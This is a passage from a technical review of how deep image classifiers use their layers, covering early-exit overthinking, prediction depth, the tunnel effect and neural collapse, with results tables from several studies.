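Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, followed individual images through four networks: VGG-16, ResNet-56, a 32-layer ResNet with four times the usual number of channels, and MobileNet, a compact convolutional network. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and attached six classifiers at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. Each classifier shrinks the feature maps to at most 4 × 4 and applies one fully connected layer. In one version, they froze the trained network and fitted only the added classifiers, which makes the classifiers essentially probes. In the other, they trained everything together from scratch, which changes the network's features.

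Their most detailed example is a frozen VGG-16 with 59% accuracy on TinyImageNet. The table shows the percentage of all test images that were first classified correctly at each point in the network.

| Classifier | Computation used (%) | Images first right here (%) | Of these, wrong at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 24 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 45 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 75 | 8 | 3 |
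| 6 | 90 | 4 | 1 |
| Network's own | 100 | 4 | 0 |

The remaining 25% of the images were never classified correctly. If every image could stop at the first classifier that got it right, the average computation per image would fall by about 43%. By the same count, 95% of images did not need the full network on CIFAR-10 (a 73% saving), 81% on CIFAR-100 (55%) and 69% on TinyImageNet (40%). The share falls as the task gets harder, as the redundancy explanation predicts.

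These savings are an upper limit, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the label. On CIFAR-10 the count also includes lucky guesses, since a classifier that guesses at random is right one time in ten. Kaya and colleagues therefore tried a practical rule that stops when a classifier gives its top class a high enough probability. The table gives the accuracy (%) of two frozen networks under a limit on average computation.

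| Network | Dataset | Whole network | At most half the computation | At most three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 84.5 | 91.4 |
| VGG-16 | TinyImageNet | 58.6 | 44.2 | 58.5 |
| ResNet-56 | TinyImageNet | 53.9 | 37.6 | 49.2 |

On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 loses almost no accuracy with half the computation, whereas ResNet-56 loses more than seven points. The size explanation predicts this difference, since only VGG-16 has a border layer at 32 pixels. *Zero Time Waste* (Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues, 2021) applied the same rule to a frozen ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy was 53.8% with half the computation, 69.7% with three quarters and 75.8% with all of it, so the late blocks mattered for many images.

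### Right early and wrong at the end

Kaya and colleagues say that a network "overthinks" an image if any of the added classifiers classifies it correctly. Overthinking is harmful when the network's final answer is wrong. In the VGG-16 example, this happened to 16% of the TinyImageNet images, or about two fifths of the network's errors. Keeping every correct early answer would have raised accuracy from 59% to 75%. In other cases, harmful overthinking accounted for as many as half of the errors.

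In this VGG-16, the layers after the sixth classifier changed the result for at least 8% or 9% of the images, although overall accuracy barely changed. The sixth classifier was right on 59.3% of the images and the whole network on 58.6%. About 4% of the images were right for the first time at the end, so for accuracy to fall by 0.7 points, nearly 5% must have been right at the sixth classifier and wrong at the end. By the operation counts, the sixth classifier sits after the tenth convolution, which is the border layer for 64-pixel images, so the size explanation treats the layers that made these changes as idle.

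Some of the disagreement may come from the classifiers rather than the layers, because two classifiers of different design will disagree on some images even when they use the same features. Comparing the sixth classifier with one of the same design on the last layer would be a fairer test.

A second reason to think the spoiled answers overstate the damage is that some of the correct early answers may be lucky guesses. If an image looks equally like two classes and each of six early classifiers picks between them independently at random, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%. Nearly every such image that ends up wrong would then count as spoiled, although the network never had a reliable answer. The confidence scores fit this explanation. Correct early answers on spoiled images had an average probability of about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers.

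Wołczyk and colleagues measured how many of these lost answers a network can recover. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, accuracy would rise from 71.5% to 82.9% if an image counted as correct whenever any classifier got it right. That would eliminate 40% of the errors, though they report over 60%, which does not match their accuracies. They then passed each classifier's scores on to the next and combined all the predictions in a weighted average. This raised accuracy to 73.6%, recovering only about two of the possible eleven points.

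Some reversals, however, involve large changes in the predicted probability. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, studied MSDNet, a convolutional network designed and trained with several exits. On CIFAR-100 its average accuracy rose at every exit, but about 30% of the test images went from right to wrong at some later exit, and for about 25% the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5. For one image, that probability was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero at the last.

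The clearest case of late layers that matter only for some inputs is artificial. Kaya and colleagues examined a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a malicious trainer plants in a network. The network was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but classified almost any image with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On the marked images, the fourth added classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the network's final output 12%, so the attack took effect mostly in the last quarter of the computation. Since the late layers of VGG-16 usually add little on CIFAR-10, a test on ordinary images alone would probably have made them look nearly idle.

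### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured the layer at which a network settles on its answer for each image. At the input, after each layer or block, and after the softmax, they find the 30 training images with the most similar features and take the most common label among them. Let ŷₖ(x) be this nearest-neighbour label for image x after layer k, and ŷ(x) the network's final answer. The prediction depth is

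d(x) = min { l : ŷₖ(x) = ŷ(x) for every k ≥ l }.

Suppose the labels from layer 0 (the input) to layer 5 are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat, and the network answers "cat". The prediction depth is 3, because the label agrees with the final answer from layer 3 onward. The image's true class doesn't affect the prediction depth, but it does affect Kaya and colleagues' count. They would count a cat as an image that could have stopped at layer 1, and a dog as one that the network got right at the input but wrong in its final answer.

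Baldock and colleagues chose nearest neighbours because a linear classifier could already separate the whole CIFAR-10 training set after the first convolution of VGG16, so a linear probe would have made every training image look settled almost immediately. Their readout requires images of one class to lie close together, which is stricter than linear separability, so it may place the settling point later than a linear probe would.

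The experiments used ResNet18, VGG16 and a fully connected network with seven hidden layers, each trained on four small image datasets. For each combination of architecture and dataset, there were 250 networks, each trained without a random 10% of the images. An image's depth could therefore be measured both in networks that had trained on it and in networks that had not.

Average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches the intuitive order of difficulty. Networks were more often right about images that they settled at an early layer. Different networks also agreed more often on those images, and the minimum level of agreement fell roughly linearly with prediction depth. The network's answers for images with low prediction depth tended to stop changing earlier in training. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10,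 prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the gap between the two highest class scores.

Late layers thus determine the prediction mostly on images where the network is least reliable. Many of these predictions are wrong, which is one reason late layers add so little to average accuracy.

In VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, some late layers also appear to matter only for some images. Some test images settled well after the border at convolution 8, but none consistently needed the last two steps. The greatest possible depth was 14, and no image had an average depth above 12 over 25 trained networks.

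### Which images settle late

Baldock and colleagues compared each image's depth when it was in the training set with its depth when it was held out. Among the birds in CIFAR-10, the network's predictions for small garden birds settled in early layers in both cases. Predictions for birds flying against a blue sky settled on "airplane" in early layers when the images were held out, but settled in late layers when the network had to learn that they were birds. Predictions for ostriches settled in late layers when the images were held out and in early layers when they were in the training set. Predictions for unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird settled in late layers in both cases.

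For the 100 images most like the ostriches in this respect, ResNet18 was right 25% of the time, while the nearest-neighbour label at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. This result partly follows from how the images were chosen, because a low depth in training means that the early layers already place an image near others with its correct label. Choosing the images also required their labels, so the method can't identify such images in ordinary use, when labels are unknown.

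Late layers seem especially important for images that a network has to memorise. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 after giving 40% of the training images random labels. At intermediate layers, the nearest neighbours of many mislabelled images still indicated their original class, and only later layers moved them towards the wrong label. The network needed its late layers to fit these wrong labels, but fitting them could not help it classify new images.

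This seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that resetting the last layers had little effect on memorised answers. Both results can hold if earlier layers already distinguish the mislabelled images in a way that nearest-neighbour probes cannot detect. Prediction depth measures where an answer becomes readable, which may not be where the network stores the information needed to produce it.

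These experiments used small images and trained the networks without data augmentation, and the ResNet18 reached only 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Baldock and colleagues expected the same pattern in larger networks but did not test this.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, found a real case like the invented example, though in a network that classifies rows of a table instead of images. They studied the 24 main transformer layers of this network, TabPFN-3. With a separate readout fitted at each layer, average accuracy over 72 datasets rose from 82.2% at the third layer to 85.6% at the last, or about 0.16 percentage points per layer. Across a larger collection of 272 datasets, 72.2% of predictions had settled by the tenth layer, and the rest changed in later layers.

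The gain from later layers was largest for ambiguous rows, whose nearest neighbours in the original data belonged to another class. The network made more early errors on these rows, so they gained more in total even though later layers corrected a smaller share of those errors than they did on clear-cut rows.

Layers with similar average performance can also make different mistakes. In a transformer adapted to detect AI-generated images, *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) found relatively little overlap between the images that classifiers at different layers got wrong.

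Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, provide evidence against a simple rule that harder images use more layers. They switched the eight blocks of an ImageNet ResNet-18 on and off in all 256 combinations for 10,000 images, and did the same with the 16 blocks of ResNet-34 on fewer images. From the outputs they computed how much each group of blocks contributes jointly. For two blocks, with v as the score of the predicted class, the joint contribution is

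v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

The groups that contributed most differed from image to image, but the overall complexity of the contributions changed little with image difficulty. This is consistent with the findings on prediction depth, since an easy image can be readable early and still receive contributions from many blocks. It suggests that when a prediction settles early, the image has not necessarily been processed by fewer layers. However, most of the 256 combinations are networks that nobody trained, so their outputs may be weak evidence about the intact network.

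Average accuracy can also hide uneven damage from pruning, which removes individual weights or filters. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) recounts that Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy, while most of the loss fell on a few classes and atypical images. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports greater damage to rare classes in medical images. These studies did not remove whole layers, but a layer deletion that lowers average accuracy by 0.2 points could do equally uneven damage.

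Some late layers may nevertheless be idle for every image. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, every training image in a residual network can stop with the correct answer within a fixed number of exits, however many blocks the network has, so adding blocks beyond that point would not help any training image. The theorem does not cover new images, so for those an experimenter still has to count how many answers change across the flat part of the curve.

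## Late layers that compress features without raising accuracy

A layer can change the features a great deal while leaving almost every prediction unchanged. In 2023, Masarczyk and colleagues proposed that the late layers of large image classifiers, which they called the tunnel, do this once the earlier layers, the extractor, have made the classes linearly separable.

### Where the tunnel starts

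They fitted a probe to every layer and placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter rule. The table gives the starting layer under each rule. One of the three datasets, CINIC-10, combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs from the same ten classes.

| Network | Layers | Dataset | 95% rule | 98% rule |
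|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

These thresholds leave room for later layers to raise accuracy. If a network is 94% accurate, a probe meets the 95% rule at 89.3%, so the tunnel could still cut the error from 10.7% to 6%. In VGG-19 both rules give the same layer, so the probe curve bends sharply there and little accuracy remains to be gained. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 they give layers nine apart, so the start of the tunnel is less clear. The ResNet probes were also placed before the residual addition in each block, where accuracy can be misleadingly low, so the tunnel may start earlier than they suggest. A second set of runs gave layer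 21 instead of 20 for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and layer 9 instead of 8 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, so a difference of one layer means little.

### Numerical rank

Masarczyk and colleagues measured this compression by numerical rank. They computed the covariance matrix of a layer's features and counted the singular values above one thousandth of the largest. These singular values are the variances along the principal components. If the variances are 100, 40, 3, 0.5 and 0.02, the cutoff is 0.1 and the numerical rank is 4. For large layers, they used 8,000 randomly chosen features.

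Ten perfectly tight clusters span at most nine directions once the overall mean is subtracted, so their rank is at most nine however many features the layer has. In VGG-19 and the fully connected network, the rank fell through the tunnel to about the number of classes. In VGG-19, the spread within each class also shrank while the average distance between class centres grew. The rank of ResNet-34's features stayed higher and jumped at layer 29, which the paper identifies as the end of the second-to-last stage.

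Since the cutoff depends on the largest variance, the numerical rank can fall even if no direction loses variance. Suppose two directions start with equal variance, and each of 12 layers stretches one by a factor of 1.5 and the other by 1.1. The variances then differ by a factor of (1.5/1.1)²⁴ ≈ 1,700, so the second direction no longer counts toward the rank, although its variance has grown. A low numerical rank shows that a few directions dominate the features, but probes on other datasets can help determine whether a classifier can still use the rest.

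### Is the tunnel just surplus depth?

If so, adding layers should lengthen only the tunnel. This happened in fully connected networks of 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers, where the tunnel always started at the fourth layer. The extractor also had the same number of layers in VGG-16 and VGG-19.

Width had a smaller effect. With a quarter of the usual channels, the tunnel started at layer 8 instead of 7 in both VGG networks and at layer 15 instead of 13 in ResNet-18. Doubling the usual width did not change the starting layer in these three networks. ResNet-34 showed no trend, with starting layers of 24, 20 and 24 from narrowest to widest.

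Masarczyk and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task by training networks on some or all of the classes in each dataset, with the same number of gradient steps each time. The table gives the starting layer under the 95% rule.

| Network | Dataset | 30% of classes | 50% of classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
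| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 9 | 9 | 17 |

Networks trained on more classes had a longer extractor and a shorter tunnel, as the redundancy explanation predicts. The effect was small in VGG-19, where going from three classes to a hundred lengthened the extractor by only three layers. In ResNet-34, going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lengthened it by ten, although both datasets have 50,000 training images.

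The paper also concludes that the number of training images does not affect the tunnel, because VGG-19's tunnel started at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and the larger CINIC-10. The ResNet-34 results support this less well, since the tunnel started at layer 21 on CIFAR-10 and layer 17 on CINIC-10, so it was longer with more images. The two datasets also differ in the kind of image, because most of CINIC-10 comes from ImageNet.

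In the most direct test, Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch, first on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The shorter networks did about as well as the full one until they had fewer layers than its extractor. They also forgot less of the first task while learning the second.

Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, cut off the late layers partway through training instead. After every epoch, they used 5% of the training images to compute the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at each layer. They labelled a layer part of the extractor if this ratio had risen since the first epoch and part of the tail if it had fallen. Once no label had changed for 15 epochs, they replaced the tail with a single fully connected layer and continued training. On four image datasets, the shortened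 fully connected, VGG and residual networks were about as accurate as the full ones. The early layers can therefore finish learning without the tail. Because the cut came only after the labels had settled, these results don't show that the tail was useless at the start. The networks trained short from scratch are better evidence for that.

### A collapse in the first 75 steps

In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the rank of the late layers dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, less than a fifth of the first epoch, and stayed low. The rank of the early layers tended to rise, and the boundary between the two trends lay at the start of the tunnel. The tunnel's weights changed less than the extractor's throughout training, but resetting them severely hurt performance.

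This timing is strong evidence against one form of under-training, stopping too soon, because the late layers compressed their features almost immediately and kept them compressed for 160 epochs.

It is weaker evidence against the version in which a layer's updates are too limited, however long training lasts. The gradient for a layer's weights is a sum over images, and each image's term is the product of a backward signal and that image's input features. If the input features lie in about ten directions, the gradient can change the layer's response only along those ten. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which collapsed features limit the gradients and make recovery harder. The paper also reports that in a fully connected network trained to collapse strongly, the gradients of the deeper layers had low rank too.

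An early collapse could therefore trap the late layers, but the shorter networks did about as well without them, so there is little sign that freeing them would have raised accuracy on the original task. Masarczyk and colleagues suggested separate learning rates for particular layers as future work, which would test this directly.

### What other tasks lose

The tunnel lowers accuracy when a probe has to predict something the network was not trained for. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell, closely following the rank. In ResNet-34, OOD accuracy and rank both spiked at layer 29. Without skip connections, both spikes disappeared and OOD accuracy fell further.

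For VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the drop began around layer 7 on every new dataset tested. It was mildest on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. When networks were trained on part of CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, those trained on more classes had a shorter tunnel and a later drop. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* reports a related pattern in pretrained transformers, where the best layer to probe moves earlier as the new data differ more from the pretraining data.

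The tunnel layers don't copy their input exactly, because that would leave OOD accuracy unchanged. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the training objective is responsible, since plain layers that copied imperfectly would also degrade the features. But imperfect copying doesn't obviously explain why the rank settles near the number of classes.

Masarczyk and colleagues measured the loss in another way, using two tasks. They trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and saved the extractor, the tunnel and a classifier after each task. They then combined the saved parts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

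| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Task 1 | 92.04 | 56.8 |
| Task 1 | Task 2 | 92.5 | 58.04 |
| Task 2 | Task 2 | 50.84 | 93.94 |
| Task 2 | Task 1 | 50.66 | 93.72 |

Exchanging the tunnels changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, while exchanging the extractors changed it by 36 to 42. The paper concludes that the tunnel compresses features in the same way whatever the task. A simpler possibility is that the two tunnels were nearly the same, because training on the second task started from the weights left by the first, and tunnel weights change little.

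Swapping tunnels between tasks was no longer harmless when the tasks had different numbers of classes. When the network learned seven classes and then three, the tunnel saved after the first task worked for both tasks, but the one saved after the second did badly on the seven classes. We would expect this if a tunnel keeps only about as many directions as its latest task needs.

After the second task, the network had forgotten much of the first, and the paper compares two ways of recovering it. Retraining a classifier on top of the second extractor and the first tunnel gave 56.1% accuracy on the first task, while a probe attached directly to the second extractor gave 74.4%. The extractor therefore still held much information about the old classes that a linear classifier could use, but accuracy was about 18 points lower when its features passed through the tunnel.

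### Neural collapse below the last layer

The tunnel resembles neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears at the last layer when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards their mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equal in length and separated by equal angles, so with C classes the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), or −1/9 for ten classes. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. The classifier's weights line up with the class means, and the network comes to predict the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

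Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for the same four signs in earlier layers. They trained fully connected networks with ten hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network and several ResNets on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. They counted a layer as collapsed if within-class variance made up less than about 20% of the total variance of its features. In each network, every layer from a certain point onward was collapsed. These layers also showed the other three signs, though the even spacing of the class means was clearest near the output. The rank of the features within each class rose in the early layers and fell in the collapsed ones.

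They also replaced late layers with fixed ones. In fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, they set the weights of the top layers to a simplex frame before training and trained only the layers below. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did no harm, while fixing more layers lowered accuracy. The result is less surprising once we write out the fixed weights. For a hidden layer of width H they are

√(H/(H − 1)) × (I − 11ᵀ/H),

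where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. With H = 1,024, this matrix returns almost exactly its input, minus the average of all the features. The fixed layers therefore did little more than copy, normalise and rectify, so the experiment is close to training a shorter network.

This collapse does not always happen. Rangamani and colleagues chose their training settings to produce it, and in the process found two convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, in which the spread within classes stayed high until the last layer.

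### A plateau in the middle of larger networks

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Are all layers created equal: A neural collapse perspective*, extended the measurements to ResNets of up to 152 layers and to Swin transformers, which process image patches in local windows. For each pair of classes, they divided the sum of the two within-class variances by twice the squared distance between the class means. If each class has a variance of 4 and the means are 4 apart, the result is 8/32 = 0.25, and if the variances shrink to 1, it falls to 0.0625.

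On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, feature compression in the deeper ResNets improved in the early layers, stalled in the middle layers and resumed in the last layers. Extra depth mostly lengthened the middle stretch and hardly changed accuracy.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.72 | 74.52 |
| ResNet50 | 95.55 | 75.91 |
| ResNet101 | 95.58 | 75.93 |
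| ResNet152 | 95.58 | 76.01 |

By the measure of Zhou and colleagues, the middle layers do the least and the last layers compress features the most, which complicates the picture of a single tunnel at the end of the network. On the CIFAR datasets, probe accuracy still rose little in those last layers, as in the tunnel. On ImageNet, however, the late layers that compressed features the most also raised probe accuracy the most. Compression seems to fail to raise accuracy only when the classes are already separable.

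Compression can also reduce accuracy. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 images with some random labels, the final layers grouped images more tightly by these faulty labels than by the true ones. As the share of wrong labels grew, probe accuracy on correctly labelled test images declined over more of the deep layers. The Swin transformers did not show this reversal at any layer.

### Why training would compress

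Training with cross-entropy can keep compressing features after the network classifies the images correctly. With two classes, the loss on an image is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the correct class's score minus the other's. An image with g = 2 has a loss of 0.127, and one with g = 6 has a loss of 0.0025. The network classifies both correctly, but the first contributes about fifty times as much to the loss, so training keeps pushing it away from the boundary. The images nearest the boundary move the most, which draws each class together.

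Other objectives have a similar effect. Rangamani and colleagues used squared error, which penalises any deviation of the scores from fixed targets. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) studied networks that predict numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph or the speed and steering angle of a simulated car. The networks' late layers concentrated most of the variance in as many directions as there were numbers to predict, so one for age. A linear rule applied to those features predicted the training targets about as well as the whole network did. The number of remaining directions thus seems to depend on the target, whether or not there are classes.

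They also found that this collapse needed weight decay. Masarczyk and colleagues, however, found long tunnels in fully connected networks trained without weight decay, so the tunnel apparently does not need it. The two studies define collapse differently, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

The most direct evidence that the objective matters comes from changing how it treats the scores. *Unpacking Softmax* divides the network's scores by a temperature T before the softmax. Raising T has the same effect as starting with smaller scores, so all classes get almost equal probabilities at first and the network has to enlarge its scores to reduce the loss. It does this fastest when successive layers line up to stretch the same direction. The stretching multiplies from layer to layer, and a few directions come to dominate.

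The table compares ordinary training with training that starts from small scores. Effective depth here uses a threshold of 99% of the final accuracy. OOD loss is the relative drop in OOD accuracy from the best layer to the last. Rank is the numerical rank of the scores.

| Network | Dataset | Effective depth (%), ordinary / small | OOD loss (%), ordinary / small | Rank, ordinary / small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
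| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 75 / 38 | 67 / 78 | 9 / 9 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 100 / 67 | 29 / 54 | 9 / 9 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 100 / 68 | 16 / 51 | 99 / 72 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 100 / 78 | 5 / 22 | 947 / 128 |

Depth, image size and task are the same within each row, so neither surplus layers nor image size can explain the difference. Starting with small scores lengthened the idle stretch and worsened the OOD loss in every case. The ordinary ResNets had no idle stretch by the 99% rule.

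### The tunnel and the border layer

For VGG networks on 32-pixel images, the tunnel starts close to the border layer of Richter and colleagues. The border in VGG-19 is convolution 8, and the probes of Masarczyk and colleagues reached 98% of the network's final accuracy at layer 7, so layer 7 is the last useful one by both measures. The two also nearly match for ResNets on CIFAR-10. With the usual first layers, the rule for networks with skip connections places the border at convolution 13 in ResNet18 and 19 in ResNet34, and the tunnels started at layers 13 and 20.

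The border and the start of the tunnel no longer match when the task changes to CIFAR-100. Its images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so the border in ResNet34 stays at convolution 19, but the tunnel started at layer 29. The results also differ when skip connections are removed. In the ResNet18 of Richter and colleagues, this moved both the border and the point where improvement ended to convolution 5. In the tunnel experiments, probe accuracy in ResNets without skip connections levelled off only about two layers earlier than in those with them. The 95% and 98% cutoffs may explain some of this gap, since Richter and colleagues compared whole curves instead.

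The size explanation fits fully connected networks less well. Every unit in their first layer receives the whole image, so by the border rule every later layer should be useless. But at every depth tested, only the first four or so layers were useful. Rangamani and Unal found collapsed late layers even in networks whose input was 8 or 11 numbers describing a simulated robot, so image size does not apply.

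The tunnel account leaves out image size, whose effect Masarczyk and colleagues could not have seen because they rescaled every image to 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images makes late layers useful, so tunnel length cannot depend only on the network's capacity and the task's difficulty. Richter and colleagues also found no tail in the saturation curve of ResNet18 at 224 pixels, even for a task as easy as MNIST.

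The two accounts are compatible for a VGG network on small images. The receptive field can explain why the layers after the seventh extract little more, and the training objective can explain why those layers compress the features instead of passing them on unchanged.

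## Training conditions that lengthen or shorten the underused stretch

Changing the training while keeping the architecture fixed can help separate the size and compression explanations. Researchers have varied the images, the number of classes, the size of the network's initial scores and the loss, and measured how much of its depth each network used.

### Tunnels measured by transfer

Harun and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They trained 64 VGG, residual and transformer networks: 52 on ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes), eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. They fitted 8,604 probes, some for the training task and some for eight other datasets per network.

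Harun and colleagues started the tunnel at the layer with the highest OOD accuracy, whereas the 2023 tunnel study started it at the 95% mark. The two definitions can place the start several layers apart. In a 17-layer VGG trained on 32-pixel images, OOD accuracy fell from layer 9 onwards, but accuracy on the training task did not reach the 95% mark until layer 14. The layers in between helped with the training task but made the features worse for other tasks. A strong tunnel in this study therefore means that its layers reduce transfer, though they may still raise accuracy on the training task.

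The main measure is the share of OOD accuracy retained. If the best layer scores 40% on a new dataset and the last hidden layer scores 30%, the network retains 75%. The second measure is the correlation across layers between in-distribution (ID) and OOD accuracy, which drops when one rises and the other falls. The third, alignment, multiplies the final ID and OOD accuracies after subtracting chance from each, so a network scores well only if it does well on both.

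The study classified the 64 networks by their retained share, averaged over the eight datasets. Of these, 39 had strong tunnels (below 80%), 13 had medium ones and eight had weak ones. Only four retained 95% or more, the study's threshold for having no tunnel.

### Augmentation, resolution and classes

In this study, augmentation with random crops and horizontal flips raised the retained share from 64.26% to 78.41% across 256 matched pairs of experiments. The table gives the retained share (%) for six networks trained on ImageNet-100. The two VGG networks, VGG-13 and VGG-19, have one fully connected layer instead of three.

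| Network | 32 pixels | 224 pixels | 32 pixels, augmented | 224 pixels, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 11 layers | 78.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 97.6 |
| VGG, 17 layers | 46.2 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 41.3 | 80.8 | 71.8 | 88.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 38.5 | 64.9 | 68.6 | 79.2 |
| Vision transformer, 12 blocks | 95.3 | 63.6 | 95.9 | 93.3 |
| Vision transformer, 18 blocks | 92.0 | 55.3 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

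Higher resolution helped every convolutional network, but without augmentation it hurt both transformers badly. The size explanation predicts no benefit for transformers, because attention lets every patch use the whole image from the first block, but it doesn't explain the harm.

A weak network can also have a high retained share. The 12-block transformer retained 95.3% at 32 pixels, but its intermediate features were never very good. Its average OOD accuracy was 32.3%, below the 36.7% of the 11-layer VGG, which retained less.

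The results closely support the size explanation in one respect. For 32-pixel images, the border layer of the 11-layer VGG is convolution 7, and Harun and colleagues show a tunnel in this network from layer 7 to layer 10. They also trained a version without the first two pooling layers, which has no border layer according to the receptive-field formula. With augmentation, this version retained 99.0%, compared with 86.9% for the original network. In the 17-layer VGG, the same change moves the border from convolution 8 to convolution 13, and the retained share rose from 66.0% to 86.4%.

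At 224 pixels, the 17-layer VGG has no border layer, but it still had a tunnel from layer 13 to layer 16. Image size therefore can't be the only cause. This comparison also adds real detail to the images, unlike the experiments that enlarged CIFAR-10 images, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

The number of classes mattered more than the number of images. When the training set was held at 10,000 images, dividing it into 100 classes instead of ten greatly weakened the tunnel. Raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 had much less effect. The retained share rose from 35.8% on CIFAR-10 to 73.4% on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images. The compression and redundancy explanations both predict this.

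Harun and colleagues ranked the conditions by training a statistical model to predict each measure from eight variables and computing how much each variable contributed to the predictions. For the retained share, the number of classes contributed most, followed by augmentation, while the number of parameters per training image contributed little. The model explained 62% of the variation in the retained share, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

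A direct comparison seems to contradict the ranking on parameters. The 11-layer VGG, with 75 parameters per training image, retained 87.2% on average, while ResNet-34, with 168, retained 62.8%. But these networks also differ in depth, skip connections and first layer, so the gap can't be attributed to parameters alone. Depth by itself mattered a good deal. In 48 matched pairs, the 11-layer VGG retained 89.2% and the 17-layer VGG retained 69.4%.

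Eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet are better evidence that the number of parameters is not decisive. The two ResNet-50s retained 82.0% and 86.2%, and the other six, all transformers or ConvNeXt networks, retained at least 95%. The ResNet-50s, the only networks with tunnels, had 20 parameters per training image, while the others had 67 to 69. Even in the ResNet-50s, the loss depended on the new task. The one trained with labels from the start retained 99.8% on STL-10, whose classes are broad, but 37.3% on a dataset of aircraft models.

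Harun and colleagues also repeated the 2023 study's tunnel-swapping experiment on a harder problem. They trained ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others, using 32-pixel images. Combining the extractor from the first task with the tunnel from the second cut accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6%. On CIFAR-10, such swaps had changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With 50 classes per task, the late layers had evidently learned something specific to each task.

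### Starting training with small scores

Unlike changes to the data, the temperature experiments in *Unpacking Softmax*, by Masarczyk and colleagues, change the training without changing the task. The paper compares ordinary training with training that starts from small scores, and also tests several values of the temperature T. Intermediate temperatures had intermediate effects. The table shows a separate set of runs for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the new dataset.

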